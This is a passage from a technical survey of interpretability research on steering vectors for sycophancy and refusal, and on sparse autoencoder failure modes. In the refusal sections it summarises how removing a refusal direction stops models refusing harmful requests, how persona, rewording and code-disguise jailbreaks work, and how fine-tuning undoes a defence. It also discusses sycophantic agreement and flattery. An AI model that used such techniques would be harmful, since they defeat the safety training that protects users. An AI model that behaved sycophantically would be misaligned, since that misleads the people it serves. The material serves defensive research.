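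The two harder benchmarks avoid some of the ceiling problem. On 2,451 prompts based on common misconceptions, not filtered by what the model knew, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of its outputs and correctly agreed with true claims (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2, which Vennemeyer and colleagues report as a selectivity of 4.5. Relative to the starting rates, the reductions were 9% and 3%, a ratio of about three to one. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9.

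The other benchmark, SYCON-Bench, consists of conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption. When the vectors were computed from labelled replies to this benchmark, the sycophancy vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, and the genuine-agreement vector 0.02 turns earlier. The vectors differed less in their effect on how many times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophancy vector and 0.10 with the genuine-agreement vector. So the separation also appears in less artificial data, but the effects are small.

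A different controlled contrast gives stronger evidence that sycophantic agreement has a partly separate mechanism. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions in three versions: plain, with a user's wrong opinion, and with the letters of two answers swapped. Both changes alter the letter that the model outputs, but the swap doesn't involve a user's view. They copied activations from the plain version into the other two, layer by layer, to see where each change took effect. The opinion took effect from around layer 12, and the swap only from layer 17.

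A few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) before layer 17 mattered for the opinion but hardly at all for the swap. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. The model used the later heads that retrieve the answer in both cases. Sycophantic agreement in this model therefore combines a signal specific to the user's opinion with the ordinary mechanism for answering.

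### Reading harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a contrast between the two kinds of request mixes harmfulness with refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed such a contrast from activations at the end of the prompt. Adding the resulting vector made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing its direction stopped them refusing harmful ones. Other researchers often used the same direction to measure harmfulness.

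A full grid would also need harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, which are scarcer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the simple contrast but changed where they read the activations. A chat model's prompt contains a few template tokens after the user's instruction, and removing them makes the model refuse much less. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

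Zhao and colleagues tested this on the scarce cases, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests lay closer to those for refused harmful requests, and the activations for refused harmless requests lay closer to those for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, both lay closer to requests that had received the same response. Activations thus appear to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and the decision to accept or refuse at the later one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have misjudged how harmful those requests were, which would also explain the result at the later position.

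Steering helps to decide between these explanations. The vectors from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal vector left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the refusal vector changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal vector seems to promote the words models use to refuse, since "No" as a judgement would mean that making a bomb was harmless. Zhao and colleagues confirmed to a reader that "refusal" in this test means answering "No", so the test doesn't show whether the model represents declining to answer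 as such.

Later attempts to reproduce the steering result had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers with a harmfulness vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reversal rate was initially 23% but fell to zero in a rerun at matched strength with random directions as a control. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Adding its harmfulness vector at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of benign ones. A random vector of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

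The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction and a refusal direction taken from a later position. The cosine was 0.98 when both directions came from the last token of the instruction, because they were computed from overlapping sets of texts. The same work found that activations at the token where the model commits to a reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Directions for the content of a request can be read elsewhere, so we should expect the architecture to make content and decision directions nearly orthogonal.

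### Putting the two directions to use

The separation also varies with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20–28. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers. The paper also extracted a second pair of vectors from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. For refusal, it compared refusals with harmful answers to the same kind of prompt, so that the prompt's content would not be a confound. This better contrast did not guarantee separate directions, as the cosine between the two reply vectors at layer 27 was still 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

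Chua and colleagues used these vectors to describe how different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) work. In Llama, asking the model to play an unrestricted persona left harmfulness high but suppressed refusal. Rewriting the request in innocent terms suppressed harmfulness, and disguising it as a coding task suppressed both.

Their defence, HARC, trains the model to activate both directions together. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

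max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness vector, p_ref is the corresponding cosine for refusal at the end of the prompt, and m is a target that both should reach. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. The same terms apply to the model's replies. Training also includes example refusals and a penalty for changing the replies to harmless prompts.

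HARC reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen, with no loss of average general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 16% in Llama and 26% in Qwen, and made Llama refuse 24% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 3.5% under HARC. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen after HARC, because they activate both directions only weakly and so gave the training little to strengthen. An attacker who can retrain the model can also undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. Within these limits, two difference-in-means vectors were precise enough to serve as training targets without a sparse autoencoder.

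### The limits of a designed contrast

Templates make it easy to balance properties, but they also make the texts unusually uniform. A vector may then achieve a high AUROC by detecting wording or sentence structure. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a LessWrong post, warns of this problem in detecting harmful requests and recommends testing on texts constructed differently. The sycophancy vectors transferred only partly between datasets. In layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, the vectors from arithmetic and from general facts had a cosine of 0.68 at the last token of the reply, but −0.12 two tokens earlier.

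The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of examples. Buchan steered at layer 8 of a 32-layer model because steering worked best there, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and genuine agreement are barely distinguishable in early layers. Even a better-balanced contrast at layer 8 might therefore have produced a general agreement vector.

Labels can also oversimplify the behaviour. In the templates, all strong praise counts as sycophantic, which makes sense when the user is a professor doing simple sums. In a follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) argue that whether praise is excessive depends on how good the user's contribution is and what one would expect of that user. A five-year-old who solves 5 + 5 may deserve praise that would be absurd for the professor. Subtracting a praise vector learned from the templates could therefore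 suppress deserved encouragement along with flattery.

The design also depends on someone listing the relevant properties in advance. A complete grid of k yes-or-no properties has 2ᵏ cells, so ten properties need 1,024 cells, or fewer if the researcher assumes that some properties don't interact. A property missing from the list can still be a confound, and what looks like one behaviour may have parts that nobody thought to separate. Chen and colleagues found such a case in sycophantic agreement. The same early heads carried the user's stated opinion however it was phrased, but when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer. A grid built from stated opinions has no cell for prompts that only question the answer.

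## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, so researchers don't have to name the unwanted concept in advance, as they do with subtraction and balanced contrasts. If sycophancy and praise each had their own direction in that dictionary, a researcher could measure how much of each an activation contains. Whether the SAE learns separate directions for them depends on its training objective.

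### From an activation to features and back

An encoder turns an activation h into a list f of activation values, one per feature, and a decoder turns that list into an approximation ĥ of the original:

f = σ(Eh + b)
ĥ = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ

Each row of the matrix E reads one feature from h, much as a probe does, and b adds an offset to each reading. The function σ then sets most of the readings to zero. The decoder multiplies each unit-length direction dⱼ by its activation value fⱼ and adds the results to a fixed vector b₀. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has coordinates. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs from the Qwen team, activations of the model Qwen3-8B have 4,096 coordinates and the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once.

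Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f),

where S penalises lists with many or large entries and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions also add a small term that revives features that have stopped activating.

The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, never reaches zero in practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured it on Wikipedia text for SAEs released by other researchers. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with about 38 active features per token left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and one with about 76 left 18.6%. The features do not capture whatever is in that remainder, so experimenters who edit a feature often add the error back afterwards to ensure that the edit changes nothing else.

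### The worked example with an encoder

The activation (1.3, 0.4) is A + 0.5B, with A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8) as before. An encoder whose rows are the interference-free probes, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), recovers the true amounts, 1 and 0.5. An encoder whose rows are A and B gives 1.3 and 1.1. Both readings are too high because A and B overlap, and a decoder that used these readings would return (1.96, 0.88) instead of the original activation.

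Such rows can exist only if there are no more features than dimensions. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the M decoder directions. To read every feature without interference, ED must be the M × M identity matrix, which has rank M. But if activations have n dimensions, ED has rank at most n. For example, suppose we add a third direction, C = (0.6, −0.8), in the plane. An exact probe for A would have to be at right angles to both B and C, but only the zero vector is.

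The decomposition is also no longer unique. The same activation now equals both A + 0.5B and 1.33B + 0.83C (to two decimals), so the sparsity penalty has to distinguish them. A penalty on the sum of the feature activations favours the first decomposition, which is the correct one, because its sum is 1.5 and the second's is 2.17. A penalty on the number of active features can't separate them, since both use two. Such ties are rare in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two pairs of directions seldom span the same plane.

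Sparsity also helps the encoder. If only A is present, with strength 1, then encoder rows equal to A, B and C give readings of 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 removes the two false readings. For the activation (1.3, 0.4), the same threshold removes C and correctly leaves A and B as the active features, but their readings are still too high.

In classical theory, an ideal sparse decoder is guaranteed to choose the right k directions if every pair of directions has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition. With k = 50, the limit is about 0.01. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions already have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so SAEs of realistic size fall outside the guarantee. They may still choose the right directions, because the condition covers the worst case, but this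 has to be tested empirically.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The main types of SAE differ in σ and S. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the four types in the table.

| Type | What keeps active features few | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Negative readings become zero, and the loss includes λΣⱼfⱼ | A weak total is likelier than a strong one |
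| TopK | Only the k largest readings survive | Every token expresses about the same number of concepts |
| BatchTopK | Only the k × b largest readings in a batch of b activations survive | The average number is fixed, but tokens can differ |
| JumpReLU | A reading survives only above its feature's own learned threshold, and the loss counts the active features | Each concept has its own minimum strength |

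The L1 penalty is easy to optimise but makes the feature values too small. For a single concept of strength 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the feature value is 0.9 instead of 1. The penalty also means the decoder directions need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve every feature value and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

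TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage by choosing which features are active separately from estimating their strengths. TopK gives every token the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. BatchTopK lets that number vary between tokens during training, but one activation's features then depend on the rest of the batch, so after training a single threshold estimated from the training data replaces the ranking. JumpReLU has to be trained with approximate gradients because its count of active features doesn't respond to small changes in the thresholds. It's also hard to know in advance which λ will produce a given sparsity, so *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the squared distance between the number of active features and a chosen target.

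The types also favour different arrangements of concepts in space. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature turns on when its reading passes a fixed value, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary. TopK keeps the k largest readings. Apart from offsets, doubling the length of h doubles every reading and leaves the same k largest, so the features that turn on depend on the angle of h. Bhalla and colleagues found this difference when they mapped which feature responded most strongly at points around a model's representation of the days of the week. SAEs with an L1 penalty divided the space with flat boundaries, and TopK SAEs divided it by angle.

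### Why sparsity can itself entangle

Suppose P and Q are orthogonal directions of length 1 for two concepts that are always active together with strength 1. Two separate features have a total L1 penalty of 2. A single merged feature M, pointing along P + Q, needs an activation value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the merged feature. Merging reduces the L1 penalty less if the directions already overlap. For A and B, which have a cosine of 0.6, the merged penalty is 1.79. If the penalty instead counts active features, merging always reduces the count by one.

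No method could separate concepts that always occur together, so this case alone wouldn't count against SAEs. But the same arithmetic also favours M in cases where the data does distinguish the concepts.

| How the concepts occur | Cheapest dictionary | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q always occur together | M | Merging |
| P sometimes occurs alone, but Q occurs only with P | P and M | Absorption |
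| Each occurs alone and they also occur together | P, Q and M | Composition |

In the middle row, the dictionary of P and M is no larger than that of P and Q, and it also reconstructs everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. But the feature for P is inactive whenever Q is present, and the feature that responds to Q has a decoder direction that contains P. In the last row, M requires a spare feature, so composition should become more common as the dictionary grows.

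This argument identifies the solution with the lowest training loss, but training may not reach it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested the prediction on artificial data in which some concepts occurred only alongside others. None of the 200 trained SAEs fully recovered the true dictionary, and none produced merges, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. Their features were diffuse mixtures that matched few of the true concepts. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence of either outcome.

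The argument has better support in SAEs trained on language models. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived a formula for when one shared direction is the most efficient way to represent a family of words such as "fruit", "apple", "banana" and "pear". They measured the gap between parent and child decoder directions in SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M. The gaps followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in families held out from the analysis. Efficiency thus seems to influence how features are arranged even where it doesn't determine the exact dictionary.

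### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad feature is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In an early case that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64 text split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting makes steering harder because suppressing one of the narrower features leaves the others in place, but a researcher can usually find them and treat them as a group.

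Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced it in a toy model with four concepts, four features and orthogonal directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one concept occur only alongside a more common one. The common concept's feature stopped responding when the rarer concept was present, and the decoder direction for the rarer concept became the sum of both concepts' directions, as in the middle row of the table. The two concepts that remained independent were unaffected.

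They looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letter of a word as the test because the right answer is always known. One SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It classified words well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it didn't respond to the word "short", while another feature, specific to that word, did. The word-specific feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But the word-specific feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the letter direction.

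To test whether the model used that small component, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature and measured how far the model's preference for the letter S fell. It fell much further than when they removed any other feature. They then projected the probe direction out of the "short" feature's decoder direction and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. Almost everything this feature contributed to the spelling task therefore came from a component that its description does not suggest.

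Their absorption rate counts a word when a linear probe classifies it correctly, every first-letter feature misses it, and one other feature aligned with the probe clearly has the largest effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from the Gemma Scope suite and smaller numbers trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption increased with larger dictionaries and fewer active features. The measure is conservative because it misses cases where the main feature responds weakly or several features share the absorbed concept.

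The evidence is narrower than the number of SAEs suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that these tests on trained models all concern first-letter spelling. In Gemma-2-2B, the measure also stops working from layer 18, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. The review's deeper objection is that models may themselves merge correlated concepts, in which case an SAE that merges them describes the model accurately and only differs from the researcher's list. Determining whether the model or the SAE merged the concepts requires evidence about the model beyond reconstruction quality.

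Absorption would affect steering if behaviours are subject to it. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for praise and a narrower one for praise of the user's code. Suppressing the general feature could leave compliments about code intact, and suppressing the narrower one would remove some praise along with anything specific to code.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but mixes concepts in a different way. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on activations built from two orthogonal concepts, P and Q. P occurred in 25% of the activations, and Q occurred only alongside P, in a fifth of those. The feature included Q at about a quarter of P's weight, though ideally it would have represented P alone.

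A short calculation explains that fraction. Leaving aside the offset and the sparsity penalty, the best single direction for squared error is the leading eigenvector of the average of hhᵀ. Here that matrix is

0.25  0.05
0.05  0.05

and its leading eigenvector is proportional to P + 0.24Q. Including some of Q makes the reconstruction slightly worse when P occurs alone and much better when the two occur together. The cause is therefore the reconstruction term in the loss, and raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the extra component never makes the feature respond more often.

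The sign of Q's contribution to the feature matches the sign of its correlation with P. When Q was less likely in the presence of P, the feature contained a negative amount of Q. When the two occurred independently, the feature contained no Q, although b₀ included the average amount of Q. When the concepts were positively correlated but could also occur apart, a strong enough sparsity penalty kept Q out of the feature. Hedging thus resembles a confound in a difference-in-means vector.

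To measure hedging in SAEs for language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of concepts that the new ones took over, their decoder directions should have changed along the new features' directions. They measured this change and subtracted the change along random directions to allow for noise. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was far greater at 4,096 features and below, and didn't reach zero at any size. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to represent stylesheet code in web pages. The old feature that changed most along its direction represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link stylesheets.

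A researcher therefore can't avoid both problems by choosing the right dictionary size. Enlarging the dictionary favours absorption, and shrinking it favours hedging.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy arranges the dictionary like a set of Russian dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the first m₁ features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. With ĥₘ for the reconstruction from the first m features, the loss, apart from any sparsity penalty, becomes

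Σₘ βₘ‖h − ĥₘ‖²,

with every weight βₘ equal to 1 in the standard version. This discourages absorption. If the general feature for P sits in a small inner dictionary that has no feature for Q, it can't fall silent when Q appears, because the inner reconstruction would then lose P as well.

But an inner dictionary is a small SAE, so it suffers from hedging. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of Q to the encoder row that detects P, while absorption subtracts some. In a toy model with one parent concept and three children, setting the inner weight to 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel, and the SAE recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

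They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 features, using ten random seeds for each setting. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each smaller dictionary gave better results than either the standard Matryoshka loss or an ordinary SAE on three measures. One of these, targeted probe perturbation, is directly relevant to entanglement because it tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves the others intact. Heavier inner weights did better on a related test of removing unwanted concepts, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. No single set of weights can balance the two faults for every feature, because the correct balance depends on how often each pair of concepts occurs together.

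*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the one-step encoder with matching pursuit, an older procedure that chooses one feature, subtracts its contribution from the activation and then chooses the next from what is left. This repeated subtraction deals with overlap between features, whereas an ordinary encoder has to detect them all at once.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

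### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start at random values. If the data determined the decomposition, two runs with different random seeds should learn the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feedforward sublayer (MLP) of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

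They paired the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In larger SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Combining many runs didn't solve the problem. Among nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

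Many of the features that appeared in only one run had clear meanings, although written descriptions predicted their activity less well on average than that of shared features. Any single run therefore misses interpretable features that another would have found. Overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries or when more features could be active at once. Allowing more active features normally reduces absorption, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between runs. They attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima.

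Agreement across seeds also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs of the same sparsity, and earlier work with smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Agreement between seeds rules out accidents of training, but it can't show that a feature stands for one concept, because if the loss favours absorption, every run may absorb the same concept.

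### Different sizes, different features

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, by which they mean a unique, complete set of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert features from a larger SAE into it. If reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If reconstruction gets worse, the new feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already represents, and has to replace an old feature instead of being added. In GPT-2, a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the nearest old feature roughly separated the two cases. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new relative to the smallest, including one that responded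 to the phrase "make sure". Reconstruction continued to improve up to the largest dictionary, so none of the smaller ones was complete.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features could be divided by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" represented each of the 49,152 directions with about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with "E". A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts identified the feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on activations.

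This happens because concepts occur in combination. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six features can describe every coloured shape with two features active at a time. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own feature, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. The larger SAE is sparser but hides that colour and shape vary separately. In the same way, a feature for "flattering agreement" could hide the difference between praise and agreement.

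The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so large dictionaries are not simply combinations of small ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. This is sensible, but it reintroduces a choice much like that of λ in scaled subtraction.

### Concepts that are curved

All these difficulties arise even if every concept has a single direction, and some concepts do not. Besides the circle of weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for colours, temperatures, ages and dates in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these arrangements manifolds and model an activation as a sum of points, each on a different manifold. A concept with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight line.

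An SAE can represent a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, in more than one way. In capture, a small group of features spans the plane that contains the circle, and these features respond together to every day. In shattering, each feature responds to its own stretch of the circle, such as one day. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping features responding and no small group accounting for the whole circle.

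They first built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs captured these best when about four features could be active at once. A lower limit produced shattering, and a higher one produced dilution. They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active features, and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. All five types needed far more features to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, so they were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

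The group of features still represents the concept, but no single feature does. Bhalla and colleagues use this to explain why steering with one feature is often ineffective. Adding a fixed direction to a point on a circle generally moves it off the circle, to a point the model may never have encountered in training. The same account may explain part of the seed dependence, because different runs can divide the same curve at different places and reconstruct it equally well.

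To find the groups, they fitted a statistical model of which features occur together or exclude each other, adjusting for how often each feature is active. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing decoder directions did not recover the groups. Features that cover different parts of one curve can point in different directions, so a cosine near zero between two decoder directions does not prove that the features belong to separate concepts.

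### The newest open suites

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, so most researchers use suites that others have released. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and two suites for Qwen models followed in May and June 2026. The June suite comes from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

| Suite | Models | Activations covered | Training text |
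|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, base and instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | Google's pretraining data, plus chats for the instruction-tuned models |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, all but one of them base models | Residual stream | Qwen's pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages |

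Instruction-tuned models matter most for work on sycophancy or refusal, because those behaviours come largely from chat training. Gemma Scope 2 suits this work best because McDougall and colleagues adapted its SAEs to real user prompts with Gemma's own replies. This data is more relevant than educational web pages, which contain few conversations in which a model flatters a user or refuses a request.

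Gemma Scope 2 also lets researchers check for several of the faults above. It uses JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. At four layers of each model, its residual-stream dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, with 10 to 150 active. For one combination of size and sparsity at those layers, it includes SAEs trained from several random seeds. Researchers can therefore test whether a feature for praise persists when the size or the seed changes. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the original Gemma Scope, so researchers could not compare seeds there. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides smaller Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

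Qwen-Scope provides dictionaries of about 32,000 to 131,000 features for every layer of its models. In one case from its report, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by their activity on that reply, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the reply then stayed in English. This is a single chosen example, and it doesn't measure what else the change affected. McDougall and colleagues say it is an open problem whether SAEs can improve steering vectors by removing irrelevant features.

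## Why an SAE misreads a finished concept vector

A concept vector lies in the same space as activations, so a researcher might pass a sycophancy vector through an SAE to check whether its active features include praise. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed that the result mostly reflects the SAE's own settings and reveals little about the vector.

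They used Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility questions with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the difference-in-means vector from 290 of the 340 contrast pairs and tested it on the other 50. They chose layer 14, where the model's preference for the corrigible answer rose fastest with steering strength. The SAE came from the Gemma Scope suite and had 16,384 features, of which 173 were active on average. Every question concerns changes to a language model, so the vector may partly represent computing, a likely confound that a decomposition could find.

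### The component that subtraction cancels

Write an activation as m + x, where m is the average over all texts and x is what distinguishes this one. Before the encoder applies σ, its readings are

E(m + x) + b = Ex + (Em + b).

Mayne and colleagues found that the average reading on ordinary text is close to zero for every feature, so the learned offsets b cancel Em. But subtracting one activation from another removes m, so the readings for a concept vector v are Ev + b, with no Em to cancel b. The vector was also far shorter than the activations they measured on 200,000 tokens of ordinary text, so Ev is small compared with the largest offsets in b.

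To see how much this matters, they encoded a vector of zeros. It contains no concept, so any active feature must come from b. The table combines the five most active features for each vector.

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |

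The corrigibility vector contributes only about 6 of the 95 units on feature 4888. At least half of the activation on feature 12695 must come from the vector, but someone who saw only the left column could not pick out that feature. Features 4888 and 15603 also ranked first and second for the six other behaviours tested, including sycophancy and refusal.

Making the vector longer doesn't help, because it multiplies Ev without restoring Em. On ordinary text, Em contributes about −86 to feature 4888's reading, and the offset brings the reading back to around zero. A corrigibility vector ten times as long would give this feature an activation of about 149.

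Leaving out b would remove this error but create another. Ev is the average difference between the raw readings on the two sets of prompts, so it includes features whose readings didn't reach the threshold on any prompt.

### Differences need negative coefficients

If an SAE rebuilds each activation as b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ, then averaging over each set of prompts and subtracting gives

v ≈ Σⱼ (f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻)dⱼ,

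where f̄ⱼ⁺ and f̄ⱼ⁻ are the mean activations of feature j on the positive and negative prompts. The coefficient is negative for every feature that is more active on the negative prompts. For corrigibility, this was true of 51.2% of the features that were active on either set. Across all seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 largest coefficients were negative. A share near half is unsurprising, since swapping the positive and negative prompts would reverse every sign. But an ordinary SAE can't produce a negative activation, so it gives these features a value of zero.

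The wrong feature can also activate in place of the right ones. Take the earlier directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.6, −0.8), and suppose the positive texts contain A and the negative texts contain B. The concept vector is A − B = (0.4, −0.8). An encoder with rows A, B and C gives readings of 0.4, −0.4 and 0.88. With the earlier threshold of 0.7, only C is active, although it occurs in neither set of texts.

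Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and inactive on the positive ones, so its coefficient should be negative. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, so moving away from feature 14004 means moving towards feature 3517. The SAE activated feature 3517, even though that feature was rarely active on either set of prompts.

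They point out that both descriptions may be correct in different contexts. Adding the vector to an activation that contains feature 14004 would reduce that feature, while adding it elsewhere might switch on feature 3517. The same vector could then have different side effects on different prompts. They left this possibility for future work.

Some newer SAEs allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both ends of an axis. In probing and steering tests on four language models, it outperformed TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and performed about as well as or better than difference-in-means vectors. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the fixed number of active features with learned thresholds on both sides of zero. It argues that ordinary SAEs need two features for every such axis and so split a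 single coherent direction between them. Features 14004 and 3517 may be such a pair. However, allowing negative values does not restore the missing m, so a finished concept vector would still be an unusual input.

### Gradient pursuit

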